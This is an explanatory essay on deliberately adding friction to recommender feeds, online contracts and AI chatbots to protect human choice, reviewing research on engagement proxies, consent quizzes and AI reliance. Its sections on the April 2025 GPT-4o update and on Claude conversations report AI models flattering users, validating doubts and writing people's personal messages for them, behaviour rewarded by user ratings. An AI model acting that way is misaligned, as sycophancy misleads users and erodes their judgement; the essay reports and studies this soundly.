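# Adding friction to AI systems to protect human choice

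## What does it mean to add friction to an optimised system?

In software design, friction means any delay, effort or interruption between a person's impulse and the completed action, such as a password prompt or a slow-loading page. Designers have tried to remove it for most of the history of computing. Since about 2010, a fairly small group of computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers has argued that designers removed too much, and that some friction should be restored, above all in systems that learn what people respond to and then supply more of it. The standard example is the social media feed, but the argument now also covers chatbots and AI agents. These writers mostly want to protect autonomy, which means acting on values and reasons that one would endorse on reflection, with real alternatives available.

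### How a system is optimised

Optimising a system means adjusting it automatically so that it scores as high as possible on a chosen measure. Recommender systems, which select and rank what each user sees in a feed, are a good example. X (formerly Twitter) publishes the code behind its For You feed, so the steps are unusually easy to follow.

The company first chose things to count: likes, replies, shares and similar reactions. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from the rest of the network. A model adapted from Grok, a language model made by the company xAI, then estimates from the user's past reactions how likely each kind of reaction is to each post. The software multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

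score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

As an invented example, suppose a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. Post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45. B ranks higher in the feed, even though the user is four times as likely to like A. What the user does next is added to the history that the model uses for its next prediction. No editor intervenes. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that predicted engagement has replaced the features that engineers used to write by hand.

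That sum doesn't measure whether the post did the user any good. Engagement (clicks, replies, watch time and the like) is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of what its designers or users care about. *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* (Frischmann and Benesch, 2023) argues that social media platforms aim for revenue and use engagement to get it. Its clearest example is infinite scroll, which loads new posts before the reader reaches the bottom. This removes the pause at the end of a page, when the reader might consider whether to carry on.

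### Why designers treat effort as a defect

*Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes efficiency as a value so basic to computer science that people in the field rarely state it. They have sound reasons for valuing it. In 2010 Google's data centres used as much electricity as 200,000 homes, so an algorithm that saved a fraction of a percent was worth millions of dollars a year. Some problems can be solved only once somebody finds an efficient method.

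People who design screens learned a similar lesson, and the title of Steve Krug's classic handbook, *Don't Make Me Think*, serves as a guiding principle. Behavioural scientists tell governments and employers to "make it easy", often with good results. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (Chen and Schmidt, 2024) cites retirement plans that enrol workers automatically and text messages that help people get vaccinated.

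Making an action easier helps people act on impulse as readily as on a considered plan. According to Chen and Schmidt, Amazon's One-Click ordering removed a useful pause from online shopping and so made it easier to buy things on a whim. An optimising system makes this problem worse. If it learns from clicks, and the interface makes clicking almost effortless, much of what it learns from may be behaviour that the user never thought about.

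### Some words to keep apart

Design friction is friction that somebody adds on purpose to serve a goal. A speed bump is design friction because somebody put it there to slow cars. A branch that falls across a road may slow them just as much, but only by accident. Smashing Magazine's *Using Friction As A Feature In Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023) gives the familiar example of a box in which users must type "delete account" before they can delete their account.

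A nudge is a design that steers choice without forbidding options or changing prices much. The automatic retirement plan is a nudge because it removes the friction from enrolling but still lets workers opt out with some effort. Sludge is friction that keeps people from something they want or are entitled to, such as having to phone to cancel a subscription that took one click to start. A dark pattern is an interface that tricks or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a countdown clock on a "last chance" offer that restarts when it reaches zero. A shopper exercises autonomy when she compares two insurance policies and takes the more expensive one because she wants its cover. If she had clicked the brightest button on the page, it would be hard to tell whether she was exercising autonomy.

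Helpful friction differs from sludge in whom it serves, and users cannot tell that just by looking at the screen. Frischmann and Benesch describe an iPhone setting in which one touch of a green button turned location tracking on, while turning it off took a touch, a warning and a second touch on red text. They hesitate to call this a dark pattern because it steers the user openly and deceives nobody. But the friction plainly serves the company, even though it works in much the same way as the "delete account" box.

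### Where the idea came from

Andrés Monroy-Hernández (2011) was already writing about friction at Microsoft Research in *In Defense of Friction*, though he added that he did not want the old telephone operators back. Two years later Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, applied the idea to his own field in "Fricative Computing", a column for Communications of the ACM. He wrote that a mechanical engineer who set out to eliminate all friction would seem insane, yet computing had more or less adopted that aim. He argued that engineers should instead look for "the right amount of friction, in the right place, in the right time". His evidence was anecdotal and consisted of overflowing inboxes and the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, which he blamed on high-frequency trading. The column offered no method for finding the right amount, which Vardi called the hard part.

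In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), the law professor Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger examine "techno-social engineering", the shaping of people by the tools and environments they live among. They fear that smart systems are making people predictable and, worse, programmable. They picture society sliding down a slope, pulled by the pursuit of efficiency. Friction is whatever resists the slide, such as a culture that objects, institutions that set limits, and citizens who stop to choose. Complacency and habit reduce it. This meaning of friction is much wider than a delay on a screen, and some later confusion comes from switching between the two.

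The law professor Paul Ohm and the computer scientist Jonathan Frankle noticed that engineers had begun adding inefficiency voluntarily. An iPhone locks for longer after each wrong passcode. One proposal against spam would make the sender's computer solve a small puzzle for every email, which takes little computing for one email but a lot for a million. One stock exchange delays every trade by a few hundred microseconds. Ohm and Frankle argue that each system solves a simple technical problem and also a harder one about fairness or trust, and that it looks wasteful only to someone who considers the technical problem alone. They like delays because regulators could adjust them. Suppose the law made a facial recognition service answer as slowly as if its server were on Mars, so that a stranger in a playground could not learn a child's name on the spot. The regulator could later shorten the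 delay by "moving" the server to the Moon (1.3 seconds) or lengthen it by moving the server to Neptune (eight hours).

By 2023 Frischmann had switched from the term "friction-by-design" to "friction-in-design", after Ohm pointed out that the earlier term would remind people of "privacy by design", where privacy is the goal. Frischmann and Susan Benesch insist that friction is always a means and never a goal, so one has to ask each time what it is meant to achieve. Frischmann illustrated this in an interview for Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps* by saying that nobody wants a speed bump every five yards.

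### Six questions to ask of any friction

To compare one measure with another, Frischmann and Benesch propose six parameters, and they work through them with the speed bump.

| Parameter | What it asks | The speed bump |
|---|---|---|
| Type of friction | Where does the drag come from, and what does it cost? | A raised strip in the road; a jolt, discomfort, wear on the car |
| Direct effect | What do people do differently when they meet it? | Drivers slow down, or take another street |
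| Architectural design | What feature produces the friction? | Height, width, curve and colour of the bump; warning signs |
| Purpose | What social end does it serve, and with what side effects? | Safety, less through traffic, a street that walkers can share |
| Scope | When and to whom does it apply? | To every vehicle, day and night, unless the bump is removable |
| Governance | Who decides, and who checks the results? | Local and state government |

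It is useful to distinguish friction's direct effect from its purpose. A speed bump makes drivers slow down to protect their cars, and its purpose is to make the street safer, which it can do even if drivers give no thought to pedestrians. Research in several countries has found lower speeds and fewer pedestrian injuries and deaths where bumps are installed. But bumps also delay ambulances and jolt cyclists who were never speeding, which becomes clear only when one asks about scope, meaning whom the friction affects.

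Roads and screens differ most in how they are governed. Pennsylvania's handbook suggests that a town concerned about speeding consider traffic calming once the 85th-percentile speed, the speed that 85% of drivers stay at or below, is more than 10 miles an hour over the limit. It also calls for a study and consultation with the neighbourhood. In Frischmann and Benesch's chart, the corresponding entry for the iPhone's location switch is "Apple decides".

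The six parameters are questions and don't produce a score, so two people can fill in the same chart and still disagree about whether the friction is worth having. *The case against efficiency* (2026) proposes another scheme, which places frictions in a many-dimensional "state space" and focuses more on how a whole network behaves when its members slow down.

### The "I agree" button

Accepting a website's terms involves almost no friction, and Frischmann and Benesch think it is perfectly rational to click the button without reading them, because there are too many contracts to read and the only alternative is to go without the service. They are bothered that contract law rests on the idea of two parties deciding to bind themselves, when here nobody decides anything. The consequences can surface years later. ExpertFile's *Digital Contracting Is Broken* recounts how Disney tried to block a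 wrongful death lawsuit by citing terms the plaintiff had accepted in 2019 with a one-month free trial of Disney+.

Long-standing proposals would have a site make users scroll through the terms before they can accept, hold the screen for a minimum time, or show the few terms that matter and ask a question about them. In terms of the six parameters, the question requires a short wait and some mental effort. Its direct effect is to make people look at the key terms, and its purpose is to provide evidence that they made a real decision. Scope is difficult to set because, as Frischmann and Benesch concede, adding friction to every contract would probably bring the digital economy to a halt.

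Frischmann and Vardi (2025), in *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design*, would go furthest on governance. They propose abolishing one-click contracts and legally requiring "demonstrably informed consent", meaning that the company must be able to show that the customer understood the important terms. Nancy Kim, who reviewed the paper for Jotwell in January 2026, describes this as replacing the customer's duty to read with the company's duty to teach. Adding terms would then mean more work for the company. Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, answer the objection that this is impractical by arguing that companies already routinely test comprehension in their online ethics training.

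In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to decide whether their child could use a learning website. They gave the parents the site's privacy policy in one of six formats, then a six-question quiz with a pass mark of five. Parents who saw plain text read for a median of 10 seconds, and 17.4% passed on the first try. Another group also saw slides recapping the main terms, each shown for at least five seconds. That group read for a median of 70 seconds, and 41.7% passed.

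However, a version that split the policy into six timed pages with explanatory notes did no better than plain text (14.5%), and 43.6% of its readers called the process a burden, compared with 17.4% for plain text. Making people wait does not by itself make them understand. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the slides and the paged version differed reliably from each other; the gap between slides and plain text is suggestive.

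Three of the formats let parents consent whatever their quiz score, and 107 of the 110 parents who failed consented anyway. In the other three formats, parents who failed could retake the quiz, and those who failed again could not consent. Even with the slides, 22 of 48 parents still failed after two attempts.

Frischmann and Benesch distinguish speed bumps, which anyone can get over, from sobriety checkpoints, which let through only drivers who qualify. A quiz with no consequences is a speed bump, and here it did not deter people. A quiz that people must pass is a checkpoint, and it produces better evidence of consent by turning away a great many people who wanted to continue. Demonstrably informed consent seems to need a checkpoint, which makes it a more drastic proposal than the term "speed bump" suggests.

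### Friction that prompts as well as restrains

So far friction has mostly meant holding people back. Chen and Schmidt, who work in design and behavioural science, think that is too narrow. They sort "positive friction" into four types, based on whether it inhibits or stimulates action and whether it serves a goal the person already has or opens up possibilities the person had not considered.

- **Saving me from myself** inhibits action for the sake of an existing goal, as a waiting period before a purchase does. Their AI examples include the line under ChatGPT's input box that tells users to check its answers.
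- **Questioning assumptions** interrupts autopilot without pushing any particular outcome. A news recommender that adds opposing views belongs here.
- **Stimulating action** uses a demand to get people moving or keep them engaged. Tesla's Autosteer requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.
- **Deprioritising efficiency** accepts slowness for the sake of something else, like the slow checkout lanes that some grocery stores run for customers who want to chat.

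The scheme is more useful as a reminder of the purposes friction can serve than as a strict classification, because some of the placements are debatable. The ChatGPT line delays nobody and requires no action, so on a strict definition it is barely friction. Chen and Schmidt also classify as "stimulating action" a tool that prompts people to reconsider a hurtful comment, though its purpose is surely to stop some of them from posting.

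Chen and Schmidt compare two measures at Twitter and count both as friction, though they act on quite different parts of the system. The first asked users to read an article before sharing it. It affected only people who were resharing or replying, and changed neither the ranking algorithm nor the behaviour of people who wrote harmful posts. For the second, Twitter opened its image-cropping code to outside hackers, who found several biases in it.

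### Slowing the person, slowing the machine, optimising less hard

The invented feed from earlier, where post A scored 0.30 and post B 0.45, makes the difference concrete.

Slowing the person means putting a step between the user and the action. For example, the feed might show the prompt "Do you want to read this first?" before letting anyone share post B. The model still computes the same scores and ranks B above A.

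Slowing the machine means making the software itself act later or less often. The feed might refresh once an hour, for example. It would still pick whatever scores highest at each refresh, but it would react less often to what the user just did. The iPhone's passcode lock and the server on Mars work this way, though a person often has to wait too.

A system can be made to optimise less hard without making anyone wait. The software might pick at random among all posts that score above 0.25, instead of always putting the highest first. A and B would then have an equal chance of the top spot. Changing the weights is similar, but it changes what the system optimises for and leaves it optimising just as hard. If a reply counted 2 instead of 10, A would score 0.22 and B 0.13, and the software would still always put the higher-scoring post, A, first.

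By the definition at the start of this section, weaker optimisation is not friction, because it puts nothing between the user's impulse and the action. It counts only in Frischmann and Selinger's wider sense, as resistance to the pull of the slope. Writers use "friction" for both interruptions and weaker optimisation, which makes it easy to use evidence about one to support claims about the other. A trial in which a prompt made people share fewer false stories would not show whether a less finely tuned feed serves its users better. The two can still affect each other. A feed learns from what its users do, so if a pause changes which posts they share, it will soon change what the model predicts they want.

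## How could a system built to please its users weaken their ability to choose?

A feed that learns from its users' behaviour serves them well only if their behaviour is a good guide to what they want. Economists use the term revealed preference for what a person's behaviour suggests she wants. Her reflective preference is what she says she wants after thinking about it. The two often agree. Someone who finishes a long article about gardening, for example, probably likes gardening. When they disagree, a system can score well on every measure its makers track and still give people things they would rather not have.

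That problem alone doesn't damage anyone's ability to choose. Some critics go further and fear that optimised systems steer people without their noticing, that constant unthinking clicks wear down the capacity to deliberate, or that people need effort to learn and to care about what they do. The remedy depends on which of these fears is right, because some would justify friction and others would require only a better proxy, meaning a measure closer to what users would endorse.

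### Potato chips and session lengths

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. But the guest may be hoping that somebody will move it out of reach. The host sees the same thing either way, and a platform that sees only clicks and watch time has the same difficulty. The paper assumes that the platform sincerely wants to make its users happy, so the problem doesn't come from greed.

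The model splits the user into two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead, and the paper treats its wishes as what the user really wants. The user works through a stream of posts or videos, and four numbers determine how the visit goes:

- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 is interested.
- **W** is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
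- **q** is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- **p** is "moreishness", the chance that an item hooks system 1. When that happens the user goes on to the next item automatically, whatever system 2 would prefer.

A visit has two phases. At first system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one brings a net gain of v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook system 1. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, which are worth nothing to system 2 and cost W each. Adding the phases together gives:

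session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would come out negative, system 2 sees this coming and the user stays away.

If W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.5, the user wants two items on average and gains 2 from each, for a total of 4. Now suppose the platform changes only how moreish its content is.

| Moreishness (p) | Items the user wants | Extra items | Session length | Value to the user |
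|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | – | – | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

As the content gets more moreish, session length triples while its value to the user falls to zero. If the platform then makes the content slightly more moreish, the user quits altogether, and the platform can't tell why because it measures only session length. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Whenever only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with zero value.

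But a longer session can also mean that the user is getting more value. If p stays at 0 and better content raises q from 0.5 to 0.8, the average session is five items long and worth 10 to the user. Five-item sessions in the table were worth 1. The platform cannot distinguish these two cases by session length alone.

Moreishness isn't always bad, since people often enjoy the things that hook them. If each item's value rises a little with its moreishness (v = 3 + p), the user does best at a p of about 0.29, where the visit is worth slightly more than 4. Sessions are longest at a p of about 0.85, where the visit is again worth nothing. The paper shows that engagement is a good proxy for value when no content is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same. Engagement can also be a poor proxy when impulse plays no part. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep people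 watching when one short video would have answered their question.

A well-meaning platform could survey people about whether they were glad of the time they spent, or check whether users come back less often as their sessions grow longer. Both would give it a better proxy. It could also add friction by inserting breaks. The paper treats a break as an item that has little value, doesn't hook users and leaves their interest in the content intact, and it shows that mixing items averages their p, q and v.

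Suppose every fifth item in the example is a break, which has no value and no pull. On the very moreish feed, where p was 0.75, the averages become p = 0.6, q = 0.6 and v = 2.4. Sessions shrink from five items to four, including breaks, and the value to the user doubles from 1 to 2. On the feed with no moreish content, the same breaks lower the value from 4 to 3.5, because they waste the time of people who were there on purpose.

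In this model, friction helps where the content is moreish and does some harm elsewhere. A platform that could measure value directly would do better to drop the moreish items, which would bring the user back to 4 without any breaks. Breaks therefore make sense only if the platform can't or won't do that.

An audit of Twitter's ranking and the "Digital Addiction" experiment both offer evidence on whether real feeds behave like this. Siding with system 2 is also a philosophical choice, and someone who thoroughly enjoyed an evening on the feed might dispute it. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work, so the user in their model loses time but keeps her full ability to choose, planning as well after a thousand sessions as she did before the first.

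### When users reward flattery

Chatbot makers run into the same difficulty with ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. In the last stage of training, such a model writes answers, the company's software scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the score. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

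OpenAI launched the new version after it did well on standard tests and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and it gave more weight to the users' approval. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began to restore the old version. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models include a section against sycophancy.

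The update changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Still, the update passed a trial in which users said they liked it, and OpenAI then withdrew it within days of its release.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is a better proxy. It later promised to block launches based on testers' judgement, even when the metrics look good. The second promise adds friction, but it slows the company rather than its users.

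Flattery also turns up in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work. In the paper's terms, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. The researchers could seldom tell a person's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user might ask Claude whether she is a good person.

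One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones, more than 95% fell within one step, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-step scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the severe cases, people had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours", and came back for the next message when they got a reply.

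The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some users who had sent Claude's drafts to a partner or relative later told Claude "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since most people who regret taking a chatbot's advice have no reason to go back and tell it.

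Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Ratings were well below average when the transcript showed that the user had acted against her values, often with regret. But they were still above average when it showed that she had taken on a false belief, and people can't mark down a mistake they haven't noticed.

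These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may simply like to defer, as most patients do to a doctor. A further test gave less worrying results than the user ratings. Companies often train chatbots against a "preference model", software that predicts which of several answers people would prefer. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers that a standard preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. Including the preference model therefore did not push Claude towards taking over people's decisions, but it did not prevent this either.

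Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes, which would be a better proxy for users' interests, and adding friction through periodic check-ins that prompt users to reflect. Their study gives more support to the first suggestion. They could not follow a person from one conversation to the next, so they can show that some users handed over a decision but not that anyone became worse at making decisions.

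### Steering that adjusts itself

Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, examines influence that people don't notice. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Both are nudges, because a driver is free to take the hump at speed or ignore the suggested route. But the hump is the same for everyone and stays where it is. When a driver ignores Google Maps, the software uses live data about the car and the traffic to suggest a new route from the car's current position.

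Yeung uses the term "hypernudge" for this kind of steering, which is personalised, updates continuously and draws on data from a whole network of users. The software uses the data to rearrange a person's options in response to what they just did. The company also keeps the data and can use them for other purposes, and patterns across the whole population change what each individual sees. Her main example was Facebook's feed. In 2015 the average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300. The feed's ranking largely determined which 300 they saw, and it showed more photos to people who clicked on photos.

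Yeung objects that many nudges work by bypassing the deliberation that autonomy depends on. Customers buy more fruit when a cafeteria puts it at the front, but few could give its position as their reason. The manager could be honest and put up a sign explaining the arrangement, but Yeung expects that this would make the nudge less effective. Online, the explanation would go into the terms of service, and Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year.

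Yeung accepts that people always choose in a context that others have partly made. A cafeteria has to put something at the front, and a feed has to put some post at the top. Limiting someone's options doesn't always wrong them, either. If I take the last seat at a bar, you have to stand or drink elsewhere, but I haven't wronged you. Yeung answers the objection that platforms are no different by pointing to their power. A speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, whereas a single change at Facebook reaches millions of people, and the company can see far more of their behaviour than they can see of its methods.

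This is a good reason to watch such companies closely, but it doesn't show that hypernudges make people worse at choosing. Google Maps, Yeung's own example, takes drivers where they asked to go. The trouble starts when software steers users towards a goal they didn't choose, such as spending more time on Facebook. Yeung also calls the power of hypernudges extraordinary without measuring it, since her paper is legal and political theory.

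It is unclear how much friction would help. A user who stops to think before sharing a post is still choosing from a list that the ranking put in front of her. Slowing the system might do more, since a hypernudge depends on constant updates. A better proxy would aim the steering at a better target, but the steering would be just as hard to see. Yeung doubts that telling people about the steering and asking for their consent can settle the matter, and she warns of harm to democracy if nothing effective constrains the companies. Her warning supports outside limits on steering, but not friction or a better proxy in particular. A speed bump is also a nudge, but it has the advantage that every driver can see it, and friction on a screen can be just as visible.

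### Does clicking without thinking become a habit?

Frischmann and Selinger worry about what people become after thousands of these encounters. The "I agree" button is a central example, even though each click may be sensible. Frischmann told the Economist, in an interview reproduced in *The perniciousness of online EULAs*, that companies have optimised online contracting to "minimise deliberation, and engineer complacency". In Scientific American's *Electronic Contracts and the Illusion of Consent*, he argues that the loss of privacy is a smaller concern than the interface leading people to act automatically, "like simple machines".

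The argument has four steps. Companies design an action so that it takes no thought, and people perform it many times a day. Performing it without thought becomes a habit. The habit then spreads to decisions that deserve thought, so people deliberate less, or less well, than they used to.

The book applies similar reasoning to devices that take over small decisions. Its introduction quotes the journalist Farhad Manjoo, who described Amazon's Echo speaker as "a kind of butler in the sky". Frischmann and Selinger reply that the device also trains its owner to think and shop in ways that suit it. In the foreword, Nicholas Carr lists decisions that people already leave to algorithms, such as which film to watch and whom to date.

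Most people would grant the first three steps. The last is much harder to accept, because a habit formed in one setting may not carry over to others. Somebody who accepts every cookie notice without reading it may still spend weeks comparing mortgages. Frischmann and Selinger complain that the public dismisses claims about dehumanising technology as alarmist, so the claims go untested. The claim in this last step is also untested. Much of their book's case doesn't depend on it, though. Riggio (2018), in *Humanity's Halting Problem*, takes the book's core theme to be social engineering in the interests of corporate elites, and that would be objectionable even if everyone deliberated as well as ever.

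Another objection is that saved effort frees people for the choices they care about. Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowerment only if people need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. They don't count drivers' inability to navigate by the stars, because GPS means that hardly any driver needs to. By that standard, letting software decide whether to leave one's husband is seriously disempowering, while letting it choose tonight's film hardly matters.

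The small decisions matter only if deliberation is something like physical fitness, a general capacity that fades without exercise. If attention is more like a limited supply, every trivial choice a machine takes over leaves more of it for the important ones. The whole dispute depends on which account is right, and neither the clicks nor the GPS example shows which one is.

If Frischmann and Selinger are right, a better proxy for what users want would not help, because even software that picked exactly what each person would have picked on reflection would leave that person without practice at choosing. Their argument therefore supports friction directly, but only friction that makes people think, and not an extra box they can tick without thinking.

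### Effort as part of the benefit

In *Against frictionless AI*, psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) argue that taking effort away might do harm even when people get exactly what they want, because the difficulty produces some of the benefit. They use "friction" to mean the experience of difficulty in pursuing a goal, which is broader than a delay on a screen.

Learning is the clearest case. People understand and remember material better when they struggle to recall and reorganise it than when they receive it ready-made. Psychologists call these struggles "desirable difficulties". People who rely on AI answers may also not notice that they are learning less. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* describes how learners mistake a fluent answer for their own understanding, and cites students who reported less mental strain with AI but produced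 weaker reasoning.

Effort also seems to make work more meaningful. People rated a pointless task as more purposeful when experimenters added friction to it. They also asked as much money for mediocre prose they had written themselves as for more polished prose they had written with ChatGPT's help. Rewarding people for the process rather than the product teaches them to value work and to persevere. Zohar and colleagues fear that people who leave more to AI will lose the taste for effort, and so leave still more to AI.

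They extend the argument to companionship. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it prompts people to call a friend, and friends disagree with them and sometimes tell them they are wrong. An AI companion that relieves the loneliness and agrees with everything removes both the reason to call and the correction a friend would give. *In defense of social friction* (2026), a comment in Science, likewise warns that sycophantic AI distorts social judgements.

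Zohar and colleagues consider the objection that an argument against removing effort would also apply to washing machines, which save work that people don't want back. They respond that earlier machines took over physical or clerical work, while AI takes over intellectual and creative work and removes nearly all of the effort, including the useful part. They also think the benefit of effort follows an inverted U, in which a moderate amount makes work more meaningful and too much overwhelms people.

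The same task, such as working out fractions, can be practice for a twelve-year-old and a chore for an accountant. The paper more or less concedes this when it says that people late in their careers, who already have the skills, can use AI to save time, while younger people risk never acquiring them. It also says it would be cruel to deny an AI companion to an isolated widow of 85. It ends up defending friction for particular people at particular stages, which is more plausible than friction for everybody but requires somebody to judge who needs it.

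*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this with randomised experiments on 1,222 people. In the first experiment, paid participants worked through 12 fraction problems. One group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and they could skip any problem.

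The AI group solved 57% of those last problems and skipped 20%. The control group, which had worked alone throughout, solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the comparison was flawed, because the control group had probably lost its weakest members. The researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could meet that threshold without knowing how to do fractions. After this and an attention check, 185 of the 191 people in the AI group remained, but only 120 of the 163 in the control group.

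A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the gap in skipping (10% against 7%) was small enough to be due to chance. Liu and colleagues report the same general pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. This would support Zohar and colleagues' argument, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The few who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%. Not using the AI can't have taught them fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated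 to begin with, in ways that three easy problems at the start did not reveal. Some of those who asked for answers may have been less able or less motivated.

The AI group may have scored lower because it missed practice, not because it lost any ability. The control group had spent the session practising and saw the correct solution after each mistake. Missing that practice would still be bad for a pupil, but it would differ from the decline that Frischmann and Selinger predict in adults who could once think for themselves.

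Nobody has shown that decline yet, and it would be hard to show. Each of these sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as evidence that AI lowers persistence and ability in general. A proper test would follow people for months, compare them with similar people who had gone without AI, and examine their decision-making rather than their ability to add fractions. Small daily losses might accumulate, or people might recover their persistence within a day of losing the sidebar.

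The argument from effort supports friction more firmly than the potato chip example does, because a user who wants the answer, gets it and is glad of it has no complaint to report in a satisfaction survey. Surveys might even mislead, since Zohar and colleagues report that people say they prefer ease yet rate effortful lives as more desirable. A better proxy might be what users can do without the chatbot a month later. Training on that measure might lead the chatbot to offer a hint where it now gives the answer, which would itself add friction. But a company would have to wait a month for that measurement, while it can collect a thumbs-up in seconds.

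## Does a pause before sharing make people more careful?

Several large platforms have added friction when a user shares something, mostly to limit false news and abuse. Friction could do this in either of two ways.

One purpose of a pause is to make the person reconsider. Many people share things without asking whether they are true. *Fact and Friction* (Gordon-Tapiero, Ohm and Ramaswami, 2023) quotes a WhatsApp user in India as saying of other users, "Sometimes they don't even read the entire message and just forward it." If a question or a short wait makes people think about accuracy, they should then stop sharing the items they doubt and keep sharing the rest.

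The other route works through the network and doesn't require anyone to think. When forwarding takes more effort, each person sends a message to fewer people, who send it to fewer still. This may prevent a good deal of harm, but it has little to do with autonomy, because a user who gives up when forwarding becomes tedious hasn't deliberated about anything. Researchers can tell the two routes apart by looking at true and harmless messages, since people who reconsider should still share most of them, while slowing the network reduces their spread too.

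### How a cap shrinks a chain of messages

An invented example shows how the network route works. Suppose 100 people receive a rumour, one in ten of them forwards it, and each forwarder uses the whole allowance of chats. The number of new readers for each old one is:

R = share who forward × chats per forward × people per chat

If every chat has one person who hasn't seen the rumour, a cap of 20 chats makes R equal to 0.1 × 20 × 1 = 2. The rumour reaches 200 new readers in the first round, 400 in the second, and 102,400 in the tenth. With a cap of five chats, R is 0.5, so the rumour reaches 50 new readers, then 25, and dies out after reaching about 100 new readers in total.

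Group chats make a large difference. Suppose instead that each chat has 100 people and only 2% of readers forward the rumour.

| Chats per forward | R, one person per chat | New readers in third round | R, groups of 100 | New readers in third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 800 | 40 | 6,400,000 |
| 5 | 0.5 | about 13 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | fewer than 1 | 2 | 800 |

A rumour dies out when R is below 1, but above 1 it keeps growing until few people are left who haven't seen it. In groups of this size, even a cap of one chat therefore only slows it. Real caps also have less effect than the table suggests, because many people wouldn't have used their whole allowance.

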